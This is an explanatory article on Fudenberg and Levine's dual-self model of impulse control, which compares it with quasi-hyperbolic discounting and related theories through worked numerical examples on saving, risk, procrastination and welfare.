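# Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model of self-control

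## The problem of time-inconsistent choice and the main explanations

The dual-self model is an economic theory of self-control. In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) treat a person as a patient long-run self and a sequence of impulsive short-run selves. The long-run self cares about all present and future utility. Each short-run self lives for one period, cares only about that period, and takes the action. The long-run self can get a short-run self to act differently, but only by giving up some utility, which is called the self-control cost.

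The model is one of several answers to a puzzle that economists have worked on since the 1950s. People make plans and then break them, even when nothing unforeseen has happened. Someone offered a modest treat today or a bigger one tomorrow may well take the one today. If the same two treats are a year away and a year and a day away, the same person will often wait the extra day. Choosing the smaller, sooner reward when it is immediate but the larger, later one when both are distant is called a preference reversal. Unpleasant things produce the same pattern. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of tedious work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but on April 1 most people would put the work off.

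### Why a constant discount rate rules out reversals

The standard theory of choice over time cannot account for this behaviour. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) trace the theory to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937. In this theory, a person multiplies utility t periods ahead by δ^t, where δ, the discount factor, is below 1. If δ is 0.9, utility one period away counts for 90 percent of its value, utility two periods away counts for 81 percent, and each further period reduces the weight by the same proportion. Economists call this exponential discounting.

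Suppose a small reward S arrives in t periods and a larger reward L arrives k periods after that. The person takes the small one if δ^t × S > δ^(t+k) × L. Dividing both sides by δ^t gives S > δ^k × L, which depends on the gap k between the rewards but not on the delay t. The person therefore makes the same choice whether the first reward comes now or next year. A very impatient person (one with a low δ) would take the smaller reward in both cases, so impatience alone cannot make someone's preference reverse as the rewards get closer.

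Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. The first is the date itself, as when a person looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday. This reason does not change as the day approaches. The second is how far away the date is, which changes every day. Strotz proved that when weights depend on distance, a person who keeps reconsidering a plan is sure to stick to it only if they discount all future dates at a constant rate. Under any other pattern, the best plan for 1957 and 1958 as seen from 1956 is generally no longer the best once 1957 arrives.

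People need not discount at a constant rate, and Strotz doubted that they naturally do. He guessed that most of us are born overvaluing the near future and that parents and social pressure train us, with mixed success, to plan consistently. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2017), in 1981 Richard Thaler ran the first experiment to find this pattern in humans. He asked people to make hypothetical choices between payoffs at different times, and they discounted much more steeply between the present and the near future than between two later dates.

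### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

The most widely used repair adds a single number to the exponential formula. A person at time t maximises

U_t = u_t + βδu_{t+1} + βδ²u_{t+2} + βδ³u_{t+3} + …

where u is the utility of each period and β lies between 0 and 1. Everything later than now takes an extra markdown of β, and the markdown is the same for tomorrow as for next year. Setting β equal to 1 brings back exponential discounting.

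Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is so close to 1 that one day of ordinary discounting makes no difference. A person choosing between a reward worth 10 today and one worth 12 tomorrow values tomorrow's reward at only 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, and so takes the 10. If both rewards are a year away, β reduces their values to 7 and 8.4, and the person prefers to wait the extra day. (A year of discounting by δ would shrink both values in almost exactly the same proportion, so the ranking would not change.) With β at 0.7 and the larger reward worth 12, the person's preference reverses whenever the smaller reward is worth between 8.4 and 12.

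The 10 and the 12 are amounts of utility, not money. Ericson and Laibson stress this distinction because someone with savings can spend today whether a payment arrives on Friday or Monday, and so has no obvious reason to treat early cash as early pleasure. Experiments that pay in money need a further assumption to provide evidence about β.

Phelps and Pollak (1968) first used the formula in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* to describe how a generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to conflict within one person and called it "quasi-hyperbolic". The name refers to an older idea from psychology. Work on animals, and then on people, had led psychologists to a true hyperbolic discount function, in which the weight on an event t periods away is (1 + αt)^(−γ/α), with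 α and γ both positive. Its discount rate falls smoothly as the event gets further away, whereas the quasi-hyperbolic rate drops once, after the first period, and then stays constant.

The two forms differ in when a person changes their mind. Suppose the simplest hyperbola, 1/(1 + t) with t in days, weights the same rewards of 10 and 12 a day apart. The person prefers the 12 when the smaller reward is more than four days away, is indifferent at exactly four days, and prefers the 10 when it is closer. Under the quasi-hyperbolic formula, with days as periods, they prefer the 12 until the smaller reward is available immediately. Laibson adopted this simpler form because it captures the steep early drop and keeps most of the convenience of exponential discounting. Economists often call both forms "hyperbolic", as the title of Laibson's paper does.

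### A self for every period

A quasi-hyperbolic person discounts the day after tomorrow relative to tomorrow by δ today, but by βδ once tomorrow comes, so their present and future preferences conflict. Economists who use the formula therefore divide the person into a series of selves, one per period. Each self controls only its own period's choice and has to accept how later selves will respond. Behaviour is then an equilibrium of the game among them. Laibson looks for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each self's choice is the best available to it after any history, given how all later selves would respond. If there is a last period, one can solve the game by working backwards from it; otherwise there may be several equilibria.

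All of this depends on what people believe about their future selves. A sophisticated person knows exactly what their later preferences will be, while a naive person expects them to be the same as today's. Strotz had already described both types. His "spendthrift" never notices the conflict and keeps making plans that later selves discard. His consistent planner notices it and chooses the best plan that they will actually carry out.

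Suppose someone must do a chore on one of three days, and its unpleasantness rises from 10 on the first day to 12 on the second and 15 on the third. Again β is 0.7 and δ is about 1. On the first day, the naive person compares 10 now with 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 tomorrow and decides to wait. On the second day, they compare 12 now with 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 tomorrow and put it off again, so they end up doing the chore on the third day, when it is worst. The sophisticated person foresees the second postponement, so on the first day they compare 10 now with 10.5 for the third day and do the chore immediately.

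Self-knowledge does not always help. Suppose the chore is replaced by a pleasure that improves with waiting, worth 10 on the first day, 13 on the second and 17 on the third. On the first day, the naive person expects to hold out for the 17, which is worth 11.9 to them then, so they wait. On the second day they give in and take the 13. The sophisticated person knows that they would give in on the second day, and because 13 tomorrow is worth only 9.1 today, they take the 10. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that sophisticated people always act sooner than naive people with the same preferences, which reduces procrastination when costs are immediate but worsens the tendency to take rewards too soon. They also find that even a very slight bias towards the present can severely harm naive people when costs are immediate and sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

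People seem to show a mixture of sophistication and naivety. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs (accounts that lock up savings until December) as signs of sophistication. They cite smokers who keep failing to quit but predict that they will quit tomorrow as a sign of naivety.

### Planners, doers and tempting menus

In the quasi-hyperbolic model, nobody exerts willpower. Each self does what it most wants, given its weights and its forecast of what the other selves will do, and β is a given trait of the person. Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1981, recast Strotz's problem to include self-control. Their person consists of a farsighted planner, who cares about lifetime utility, and a myopic doer, who cares only about the present. The two exist at the same time,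 unlike Strotz's selves, who succeed one another. Thaler and Shefrin compared the conflict between them to that between a firm's owners and its managers, whose interests also diverge and whom the owners can restrain.

The planner can restrain the doer through willpower, which works but is mentally taxing, or through a rule that narrows what the doer may do, such as never borrowing to pay for a holiday. How much self-control a person shows depends on how taxing it is in each situation, so it can vary even when the way the person discounts the future does not. The theory predicts that a compulsory pension plan will raise total saving. The plan saves money on the person's behalf without any willpower, so people should not cut their other saving by the full amount. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 2014 study by Raj Chetty and colleagues that supports this prediction.

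Fudenberg and Levine describe their model as similar in spirit to Thaler and Shefrin's planner-doer model. They aimed for a more general and more exact theory, because Thaler and Shefrin's covered only the choice between consuming and saving and was less specific about the cost of self-control.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, reached a similar idea without dividing the person into separate selves. They start from a person's preferences over menus, which are sets of options the person will choose from later. In their model an extra option can make a menu worse by being tempting, whereas in ordinary theory it can't, because the person can ignore it. They derive a formula from axioms about how people rank menus. Each option x has a value u(x), which is its value to the person if it were the only option available, and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu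 is the highest u(x) + v(x) among its options, minus the highest v(x).

Suppose fruit has u = 10 and v = 1, and cake has u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only fruit is worth 10, and a menu with only cake is worth 4. If both are on the menu, the person eats the fruit because its total, u + v, is higher, at 11 against 9. But the menu is worth only 11 − 5 = 6, which is 4 less than fruit alone, because the person has to resist the cake. If the cake's temptation value, v, rises to 8, its total becomes 12. The person then eats the cake, and the menu is worth 4, the same as cake alone.

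Gul and Pesendorfer's follow-up paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), presented their approach as a time-consistent explanation of preference reversals. This is possible because, as Ericson and Laibson point out, choices can be inconsistent even when preferences are consistent. If asked on Monday what they would want to do on Friday with the cake in front of them, the fruit-eater would give the same answer as on Friday. A binding choice made on Monday can differ because it is made without temptation. A quasi-hyperbolic person, by contrast, wants something different on Friday than they did on Monday.

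### The demand for commitment

A commitment is a step taken now that removes or limits a later temptation. Exponential discounters have no use for commitments, except for strategic reasons involving other people, because their later choices will be the ones they want now. So when people pay to restrict themselves, it is good evidence against the standard model. In 1955 Strotz gave the examples of Christmas clubs, which had poor rates of return, and his own academic salary, which he took in twelve instalments instead of nine at some loss of interest. Laibson extended the idea to assets that are hard to turn into cash quickly, such as houses and pensions, and noted that they made up more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994. His figure is suggestive at best, since people also buy houses to live in and pensions for the tax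 relief.

Demand for commitment does not by itself distinguish between quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the planner-doer model, temptation preferences and the dual-self model, because all four predict some of it, at least from people who foresee their own behaviour. (Ericson and Laibson count several other theories in which people favour the present but have no taste for commitment.) A sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic person wants to restrict a later self whose choices look bad from today's perspective. Thaler and Shefrin's planner wants rules because they save willpower. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner would pay to have cake taken off the menu. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a short-run self does not care about options that only later selves will face, so the long-run self can restrict those options with almost no effort and avoid a harder struggle later. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge the overlap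 in the case of gym members who pay in advance to make themselves exercise, which both their model and the quasi-hyperbolic one imply.

Joining a Christmas club does not show which explanation applies to a person, so telling the explanations apart requires evidence about which options people choose to remove. A sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic person gains nothing by removing an option that neither they nor any later self would take. But if exercising self-control lowers utility, a person may be willing to pay to remove an option even if they would have resisted it, as the fruit-eater would pay to have the cake taken away.

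Demand for commitment is weaker than one might expect. Ericson and Laibson report that pure commitment products are rare in markets and that people usually offer little for them, even in laboratory experiments designed to measure demand. Strotz attributed weak demand to uncertainty. People who do not know what they will want or need next year will also pay to keep their options open, which makes them less willing to commit. Naivety would also reduce demand, because only people who expect a self-control problem will pay to prevent it. So would self-control that takes little effort. Weak demand for commitment is therefore about as hard to attribute to a single theory as strong demand.

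## The 2006 model: a patient self pays to restrain a myopic one

Fudenberg and Levine model self-control as a game between the long-run self and a succession of short-run selves. Each period starts from a state, which includes everything from the past that still matters, such as the person's wealth. The long-run self moves first and picks a self-control action, which changes how much the short-run self would enjoy each of its options. It can always use no self-control, which leaves the options as they were. The short-run self observes this action and takes the option it now likes best. Its choice, the current state and possibly chance determine the next period's state, and then a new short-run self takes over.

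Suppose a student can go to a party, worth 10 to them tonight, or study, worth 4 tonight and another 8 next period. Without self-control, the short-run self goes to the party. The long-run self could make the student dwell on the coming exam, which lowers the value of the party to 2 and the value of studying tonight to 3. The short-run self then studies. The self-control cost is 1, because studying is now worth 3 tonight instead of 4. The party's larger loss of value doesn't add to this cost, because the student doesn't go. If δ is 0.9, the later benefit is worth 7.2 tonight, so studying is worth 3 + 7.2 = 10.2 in total, and the long-run self prefers it to the party, worth 10. If dwelling on the exam reduced the value of studying tonight to 2.5, the total would be 9.7, and the long-run self would let the student go out.

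Within a period, both selves have the same utility, including the cost of self-control. They differ only in that the long-run self also cares about later periods, so it restrains one short-run self for the benefit of later ones. Fudenberg and Levine therefore take the long-run self's utility as the obvious measure of the person's welfare.

The long-run self decides each period how much self-control to exert and cannot commit to a plan for the whole game. Self-control affects the future only through the option the short-run self takes, so people in this model cannot strengthen their willpower by practising it. Fudenberg and Levine do not specify what a self-control action consists of, since the model's observable predictions are about what people do.

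### From a game to one person's problem

The main result rests on four assumptions:

- Self-control is costly: using any of it lowers the utility of whatever the person ends up doing.
- Self-control is always possible: for every option, some self-control action will get the short-run self to take it.
- Utility is continuous: small changes in the option or in the self-control action cause only small changes in utility.
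- Ties are cheap to break: if the short-run self is indifferent between options, the long-run self can tip the balance at negligible cost.

(A further technical condition limits the growth of utility so that its discounted sum stays finite.) The second assumption is strong because it means no temptation is irresistible. Fudenberg and Levine contrast it with a 2004 model of addiction by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which a person sometimes enters a "hot" state and takes the drug regardless of what their cooler self wants.

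Given these assumptions, each option a in each state y has a definite self-control cost, C(y, a), which is the utility lost under the cheapest self-control action that gets the short-run self to take it. The option that the short-run self likes best anyway costs nothing. Now imagine a single person who chooses the options directly and maximises the expected value of

Σ δ^(t−1) × [u(y_t, a_t) − C(y_t, a_t)]

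where u is utility without self-control and the sum runs over all periods. Fudenberg and Levine's equivalence theorem states that the equilibria of the game produce exactly the same behaviour as the solutions to this one-person problem. An equilibrium here requires every short-run self to take its best option in every situation that could arise, and the long-run self to plan accordingly.

The proof starts from the fact that the long-run self can't get more from any pattern of behaviour in the game than the one-person formula gives for it, because C is calculated from the form of restraint that loses the least utility. Suppose the long-run self follows a solution to the one-person problem and uses that form of restraint to bring about each option. Any departure from this plan would lead to another pattern of behaviour, worth at most what the formula gives for that pattern, which is no more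 than it gives for the solution. The long-run self therefore has no reason to depart, so the plan is an equilibrium.

For the converse, suppose that behaviour in some equilibrium did not solve the one-person problem. Then some other plan would be better by a definite amount. The long-run self could carry out that plan by making the short-run self strictly prefer each option in it, at a cost as close to C as it likes. If it kept the excess over C below the gain, it would be better off, so the original behaviour could not have been an equilibrium.

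The theorem makes the model much easier to use. Each short-run self faces a simple choice within one period and does not need to forecast what later selves will do. The one-person problem discounts at a constant rate, so a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow. The long-run self therefore gains nothing from committing in advance to a level of self-control, though it can still gain from commitments that remove temptations.

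### Linear cost

For most applications Fudenberg and Levine use a linear cost:

C = γ × (best available utility − utility obtained)

The best available utility is the temptation, and the difference in brackets is the forgone utility. For the student, the forgone utility is 10 − 4 = 6, so a cost of 1 means γ is 1/6. With linear cost, studying is worth 4 − 6γ + 7.2, so the student studies if γ is below 0.2.

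Subtracting this cost from the utility obtained leaves (1 + γ) × utility obtained − γ × temptation. The person's choice cannot change the current temptation, so they choose as if present utility counted 1 + γ times. This is why the model often resembles quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The temptation still makes them worse off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, each option has a temptation value of γ times its immediate utility. Fudenberg and Levine show that the linear version satisfies the Gul-Pesendorfer axioms. They chose a linear cost for its simplicity, but argue in the same paper that a convex cost is more realistic.

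### How much the person saves

The first application is to a person who lives forever, has no income except a fixed return on their savings, and cannot borrow. Each period they save a fraction a of their wealth y and spend the rest. The utility of spending is logarithmic, so doubling spending always adds the same amount of utility.

The short-run self wants to spend everything, which would give log(y). Saving a fraction a gives log(y) + log(1 − a), so the foregone utility is −log(1 − a). This depends on the fraction saved but not on wealth, which means that saving half is equally hard for a rich person and a poor one. After subtracting the self-control cost, utility in the period is

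log(y) + (1 + γ) log(1 − a)

Fudenberg and Levine prove that there is a single best plan, and that it saves the same fraction every period. Saving a larger fraction lowers the second term in every period but makes later wealth higher. Added up over all periods, the parts of discounted utility that depend on a are

(1 + γ) log(1 − a) / (1 − δ) + δ log(a) / (1 − δ)²

At the maximum, (1 + γ)/(1 − a) = δ/((1 − δ)a), which rearranges to

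a = δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

With δ at 0.9, the person saves 90 percent of their wealth each period if γ is 0, about 82 percent if γ is 1 and 60 percent if γ is 5. Spending changes proportionally more, rising from 10 percent of wealth to about 18 and 40 percent. When periods are short and δ is close to 1, the person spends nearly 1 + γ times as much as someone without self-control costs. The return on savings does not appear in the formula, as is standard with logarithmic utility.

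### The bank and the nightclub

People can also protect their savings by keeping money out of reach. To model this, Fudenberg and Levine split each period into a visit to a bank and a visit to a nightclub. At the bank, the person divides their wealth between savings and pocket cash but cannot consume anything. At the nightclub, they spend some or all of the pocket cash, and whatever is left goes back to the bank.

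Nothing at the bank tempts the short-run self, so the long-run self can choose how much to withdraw without having to restrain it. It withdraws a fraction 1 − δ of wealth, which is what a person without a self-control problem would spend. The short-run self then spends all of it, as the long-run self intended. The savings rate returns to δ, and the person incurs no self-control cost. With δ at 0.9 and γ at 5, access to the bank raises the savings rate from 60 to 90 percent.

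This arrangement works only for money the person expected to have. Suppose they unexpectedly receive an amount z at the nightclub, on top of pocket cash of x. They had chosen x so that the last dollar spent was worth as much as the last dollar saved, which with logarithmic utility is 1/x. If they spend the whole windfall, the last dollar spent is worth only 1/(x + z). Saving that dollar would sacrifice this utility and also incur a self-control cost of γ times as much, so it is worthwhile only if 1/x > (1 + γ)/(x + z), or z > γx. The person therefore spends all of any windfall up to γ times their pocket cash and saves part of a larger one.

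Someone with $300 in pocket cash, $300,000 in wealth and a γ of 0.05 has a threshold of $15, so they spend all of a $15 windfall. If they receive $105, they spend about $15.09 and save the rest. If the $105 arrived in their bank account instead, they would raise their spending that period by only about 10 cents. These figures imply that they spend a thousandth of their wealth between bank visits, which at an interest rate of 10 percent a year means a visit every three or four days.

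The extreme prediction that people spend all of a small windfall depends on their making only one nightclub visit before returning to the bank. With several visits, they would keep some of the money for later ones. Fudenberg and Levine conjecture that people would still spend more out of cash than out of bank money, which is what their account of risk requires. Cash machines also make it harder to limit spending by carrying less cash. A person who knows they can withdraw $300 at the nightclub will bring $300 less, but they will need self-control if they want to spend less than $300.

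Few people literally ration themselves with banknotes, and Fudenberg and Levine later relaxed this part of the model. *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* (2011) interprets pocket cash as the amount the short-run self feels entitled to spend. A mental rule such as "no more than $100 tonight" could then limit spending just as an empty wallet would. This is more realistic, but it makes pocket cash harder to observe. It can still be checked to some extent, because in the theory it equals what the person normally spends over the short-run self's horizon, which Fudenberg and Levine put at about a day to a week.

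### Rabin's paradox of risk aversion

The bank and nightclub model also offers a solution to a puzzle about risk. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. The usual explanation is that an extra dollar is worth less to people the wealthier they are. In 2000 Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation has absurd consequences. If a person would turn down the bet at every level of lifetime wealth below $350,000, then at $340,000 they must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, which hardly anyone would do. Turning down the small bet means the next $105 is worth less to the person than the last $100, so the value of a dollar must fall by at least 4.7 percent over every $205 of wealth. These falls compound, so further gains are soon worth very little.

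In Fudenberg and Levine's model, people judge small bets against their pocket cash and large ones against their wealth. Suppose the person with $300 in pocket cash is again at the nightclub, and someone offers them the small bet. If they lose $100, they have only $200 to spend that night, and their utility falls by log(300/200), or 0.405. If they win $105, they spend about $15 and save the rest, and their utility rises by 0.336 after the self-control cost, so they turn the bet down. They cannot cover a $4,000 loss from their pocket, so they have to judge the large bet against their money in the bank. They accept it because losing would cost them just over 1 percent of their wealth, while winning would more than triple it. With logarithmic utility, anyone with at least $4,026 in wealth would do the same.

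The small bet would be unattractive to this person even if γ were zero, because a loss has to come out of the night's spending whether or not they have a self-control problem. If every dollar gained were worth the full 1/300, winning $105 would still raise utility by only 0.35, and the prize would have to be about $122 to make up for the loss. The bet is unattractive because the person is short of cash, and self-control is only one possible reason for that. Fudenberg and Levine point out that someone who carries little cash for fear of theft would also be averse to small losses.

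They propose to separate the two explanations with bets in which people can win money but not lose it. Fear of theft gives people no reason to treat a cash gain differently from a gain in the bank, so it predicts little risk aversion over small gains. The dual-self model predicts a substantial amount. But the predicted difference is tiny for the person with $300 and a γ of 0.05, who values an even chance of winning $15 at $7.41, only 9 cents less than its average payoff. The test would work better on people with less pocket cash or a higher γ.

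### Money as a temptation, and the evidence on risk

Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge a difficulty in applying the model to experiments. People seem to find immediate payments tempting, even though nobody can consume currency. They suggest that the short-run self has learned to treat money as a cue for a reward, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a bell, but they do not explain when or why this happens. In their model, only consumption gives utility, so a payment tempts people only if they can spend it right away. Risk aversion in an experiment should therefore depend on things like how much cash the subjects are carrying and how far they are from a cash machine.

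The simple logarithmic version also has trouble matching the risk aversion found in experiments. If the small bet is shrunk to an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $10.50, the person with $300 in pocket cash accepts it, and would reject it only with less than $210. In the working paper *Self Control, Risk Aversion, and the Allais Paradox* (2006, revised 2009), Fudenberg and Levine concede that experimental subjects are averse to risk at much smaller stakes than Rabin's. To match this behaviour, the 2006 model needs parameter values that conflict with intuition and other data.

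The model has problems at higher stakes too. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2007), in *Is There A Plausible Theory for Risky Decisions?*, tested several theories of risk with real experiments instead of thought experiments like Rabin's. According to Fudenberg and Levine, the stakes were relatively high, and Cox and colleagues argued that the version of the dual-self model with linear cost and logarithmic utility could not plausibly explain people's choices. Fudenberg and Levine agreed that the simple logarithmic model did not fit observed risk aversion, but left open whether their more complex 2011 model would fit the same data. That model makes people more averse to risks in immediate spending and lets the cost of self-control be convex.

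## Where the model agrees with hyperbolic discounting and where it differs

At the nightclub, the dual-self model and quasi-hyperbolic discounting predict the same spending. Suppose a person has m dollars in hand, spends c of them and takes the rest back to the bank. Let V be the value of the wealth they will have next period. The person then maximises one of these:

Dual-self: (1 + γ) log(c) − γ log(m) + δV

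Quasi-hyperbolic: log(c) + βδV

V is the same in both lines, because under either model the bank lets the person ration their later spending without a struggle. The person cannot change m, so the middle term of the first line has no effect on what they spend. Dropping that term and dividing the rest by 1 + γ gives log(c) + δV/(1 + γ), which is the second line with β = 1/(1 + γ). For example, γ = 1 matches β = 0.5, and γ ≈ 0.43 matches β = 0.7.

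Fudenberg and Levine add that the two models rank gambles at the nightclub identically. By their formula, this is exactly true only for prizes small enough that the person would spend them in full. Larger prizes change m, and the term that dropped out above then matters. For example, suppose someone with $300 in pocket cash, $300,000 in wealth and a γ of 1 can choose between $300 for certain and a 40 percent chance of $900. The dual-self person gambles, while the matching quasi-hyperbolic person takes the $300.

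The match also holds in the savings problem without a bank. If all later selves save a constant fraction of their wealth, a quasi-hyperbolic person with logarithmic utility does best to save a fraction βδ/(1 − δ + βδ) of wealth. Substituting β = 1/(1 + γ) gives the dual-self savings rate, δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)).

In both problems, today's choice does not affect how hard self-control will be later. The bank removes the need for self-control, and without the bank, its difficulty does not depend on wealth. The model's predictions differ from those of hyperbolic discounting when putting something off means facing the same struggle again.

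### Procrastination

Suppose that each period a person can either do a task or put it off and enjoy some leisure. The value of the leisure, x, varies at random (with the weather, say), and the person learns it at the start of the period. Doing the task brings benefits from the next period on, with a present value of B. The short-run self always prefers the leisure, so doing the task has a self-control cost of γx. The person is indifferent when

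B − γx = x + δW

where W is the expected value, next period, of still having the task to do. They act whenever x is below the cutoff (B − δW)/(1 + γ). A higher γ also reduces W, because it makes the task harder to do later, and this pushes the cutoff back up. But Fudenberg and Levine prove that the net effect is a lower cutoff and a longer expected delay.

For example, suppose δ is 0.9, B is 50, and leisure is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. Someone with no self-control costs acts when leisure is worth less than about 2.4, taking a little over four periods on average to do so. With a γ of 1, the cutoff falls to about 1.5 and the average rises to nearly seven periods.

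Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that gym members were slow to cancel and blamed quasi-hyperbolic discounting combined with naivety. Fudenberg and Levine reply that some delay is no sign of a self-control problem, since even someone without one waits for a dull day to cancel. They also doubt that the members were naive about their own impulsiveness. People have had many chances to learn how impulsive they are and far fewer to learn how much they would like a gym, so members may have misjudged the gym instead. This explanation is plausible for a new membership, but less so for smokers who are always about to quit tomorrow, since they have had plenty of chances to learn that they won't.

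The two models also differ when the person has perfect foresight. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the person. The report is worth the same whenever they write it, and there is no ordinary discounting.

A sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic person with a β of 1/2 would put the report off on the third Saturday, because 8 now is more than half of 13, which is 6.5. On the second Saturday they know this, so they compare 5 now with 6.5 and write it. On the first Saturday they compare 3 now with half of 5, which is 2.5, and wait. They therefore write the report on the second Saturday or, if something stops them then, on the last.

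For a dual-self person with the matching γ of 1, the self-control needed to miss a film costs as much as the film itself. The last Saturday has no self-control cost, because they have no choice by then but to write the report. The four Saturdays therefore cost 6, 10, 16 and 13, so they write the report on the first. If γ were above 10/3, the first Saturday would cost more than 13 and they would wait for the last one. At exactly 10/3, they would be indifferent between the two. They never plan to write it on a Saturday in between.

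The quasi-hyperbolic person waits on the first Saturday because they give the next film only half weight. They ignore how hard it will be to miss that film, whereas the long-run self counts that effort as a cost. According to Fudenberg and Levine, George Loewenstein and O'Donoghue showed in 2004 that this is the only difference. If each period's long-run self ignored future self-control costs, the dual-self model would become a game between long-run selves with the same outcome as ordinary quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

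Some readers objected that the dual-self model gets procrastination wrong. In the model, if nothing is uncertain and every period is alike, a person either acts at once or never acts, yet people often put a task off for a while and then do it. Fudenberg and Levine answered that real tasks nearly always involve some uncertainty or change over time, and that their result on delay holds even if leisure has almost the same value in nearly every period. They think the right test is whether the model needs an implausible amount of uncertainty to explain the delays we observe. Their answer is reasonable, but they knew of no experiments that settled that question.

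### One equilibrium or several

Quasi-hyperbolic selves have to guess what later selves will do, and more than one set of guesses can be correct. Suppose a chore costs 10 in effort on the day a person does it, and each day of delay adds a fee of 6 to be paid afterwards. Let β be 1/2 and δ about 1. Doing the chore now costs 10. If tomorrow's self will do it, waiting costs half of 16, or 8, so today's self waits. If tomorrow's self will wait and the following day's self will do it, waiting costs half of 22, or 11, so today's self does it. In one equilibrium the person is willing to act only on odd days, in another only on even days, and the person's preferences don't determine which one occurs.

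A dual-self person with a γ of 1 would lose 20 by doing the chore today or 26 by doing it tomorrow, so they do it today. Fudenberg and Levine regard the quasi-hyperbolic model's alternating equilibria as artificial and would be surprised to see anyone behave that way. They show that the same problem can arise when the value of leisure is random. The quasi-hyperbolic model then has an equilibrium much like the dual-self outcome, but for some parameter values it also has one in which selves in odd periods never act and selves in even periods always do. An economist could rule out the second kind by assumption, but Fudenberg and Levine prefer a model that implies a unique equilibrium.

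Defenders of quasi-hyperbolic discounting have since solved much of this problem for models of saving. In *Instantaneous Gratification*, Harris and Laibson (2012) let "the present" last for a random length of time, after which a new self takes over. They then shrink its average length towards zero, so that each self controls only an instant but still gives that instant more weight than everything after it. They prove that the resulting value of wealth is the same as in a certain one-person problem with a different utility function. This value is unique, and the game has only one solution. The proof requires random asset returns, but any amount of randomness is enough, however small.

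The length of a period matters a great deal. Laibson and Maxted (2022), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, solved one model of household saving with periods of different lengths, setting β at 0.5. With periods of a year, an extra penny would cut a household's annual spending by about 40 percent at some levels of wealth. This happens because today's self may save more to push the next self into spending less. With periods of two weeks or less, these jumps disappeared and the results were almost the same as in continuous time. Laibson and Maxted list seven papers from 2007 to 2022 that use the continuous-time version.

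This removes much of the dual-self model's advantage in household finance, where incomes and returns are always uncertain. The advantage remains for the chore above, which involves no randomness. Laibson and Maxted find that without regular shocks, erratic equilibria persist however short the periods are.

### Whose utility counts

Fudenberg and Levine measure welfare by the long-run self's utility. Quasi-hyperbolic selves disagree with one another, so it is less obvious how to measure their welfare. Under one criterion, a change is an improvement only if no self is worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider this too strict, because a single self can block a change that nearly all the others want. They prefer to judge outcomes from an imaginary earlier period in which the person has nothing to decide and does not favour the present, which amounts to setting β to 1. In *Present Bias* (2015),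 they noted that the two criteria often lead to the same conclusion and predicted that economists would settle on their own. In Harris and Laibson's model, the selves' disagreement disappears from the welfare measure because each self overvalues only an instant.

In the film example, the strict criterion can't rank the first Saturday above the second, because the self on the first Saturday prefers the second. By O'Donoghue and Rabin's criterion, the best outcome is a loss of 3. The sophisticated person loses 2 more by waiting a week, and a naive person loses 10 more by waiting until the last Saturday.

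The dual-self measure also includes the effort of self-control. The person with a γ of 1 writes the report on the first Saturday, as they should, but at a cost of 6. Committing in advance to that Saturday would gain them 3 without changing what they do. The same commitment would be worth nothing to a quasi-hyperbolic person who was going to write it then anyway. Policies that remove temptations therefore tend to look better under the dual-self model, even when two people with matching parameters behave identically. Fudenberg and Levine warn against drawing strong policy conclusions from any such measure, since a government may be no better than the people themselves at judging what is good for them.

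### Evidence from brain scans

Fudenberg and Levine also argued that two selves fit the brain better than a new self every period. They cited a 2004 brain-imaging study by Samuel McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen. Parts of the limbic system linked to dopamine were especially active when a choice included an immediate reward. Regions of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and relatively more active when people chose the later reward. This pattern suggests that an impulsive system and a patient one work side by side.

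A 2007 study by Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher weakened that reading. They reported that activity in several of the supposedly impulsive regions tracked how much each person valued delayed money, which suggests that those regions do not respond only to immediate rewards. Fudenberg and Levine had already called the fit between their model and the brain crude, because many regions process rewards and the links between them are more complex than one system controlling another. They treated the brain evidence as extra support for the model. Losing it makes the model less appealing as psychology but does not affect its predictions about choice.

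### Interest rates that fall gradually

The quasi-hyperbolic model and the 2006 dual-self model both wrongly predict that the interest rate people apply to delayed money drops only once, when experiments show a gradual decline. In 1995 Joel Myerson and Leonard Green asked people how much hypothetical money now would be worth as much to them as a hypothetical $1,000 after various delays. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) used the answers to calculate the implied annual interest rate between each delay and the next. It was 132 percent over the first week or so, 41 percent between one and six months, and 6.6 percent between 10 and 25 years. Experiments with real payments have found a smaller decline, but it is still gradual.

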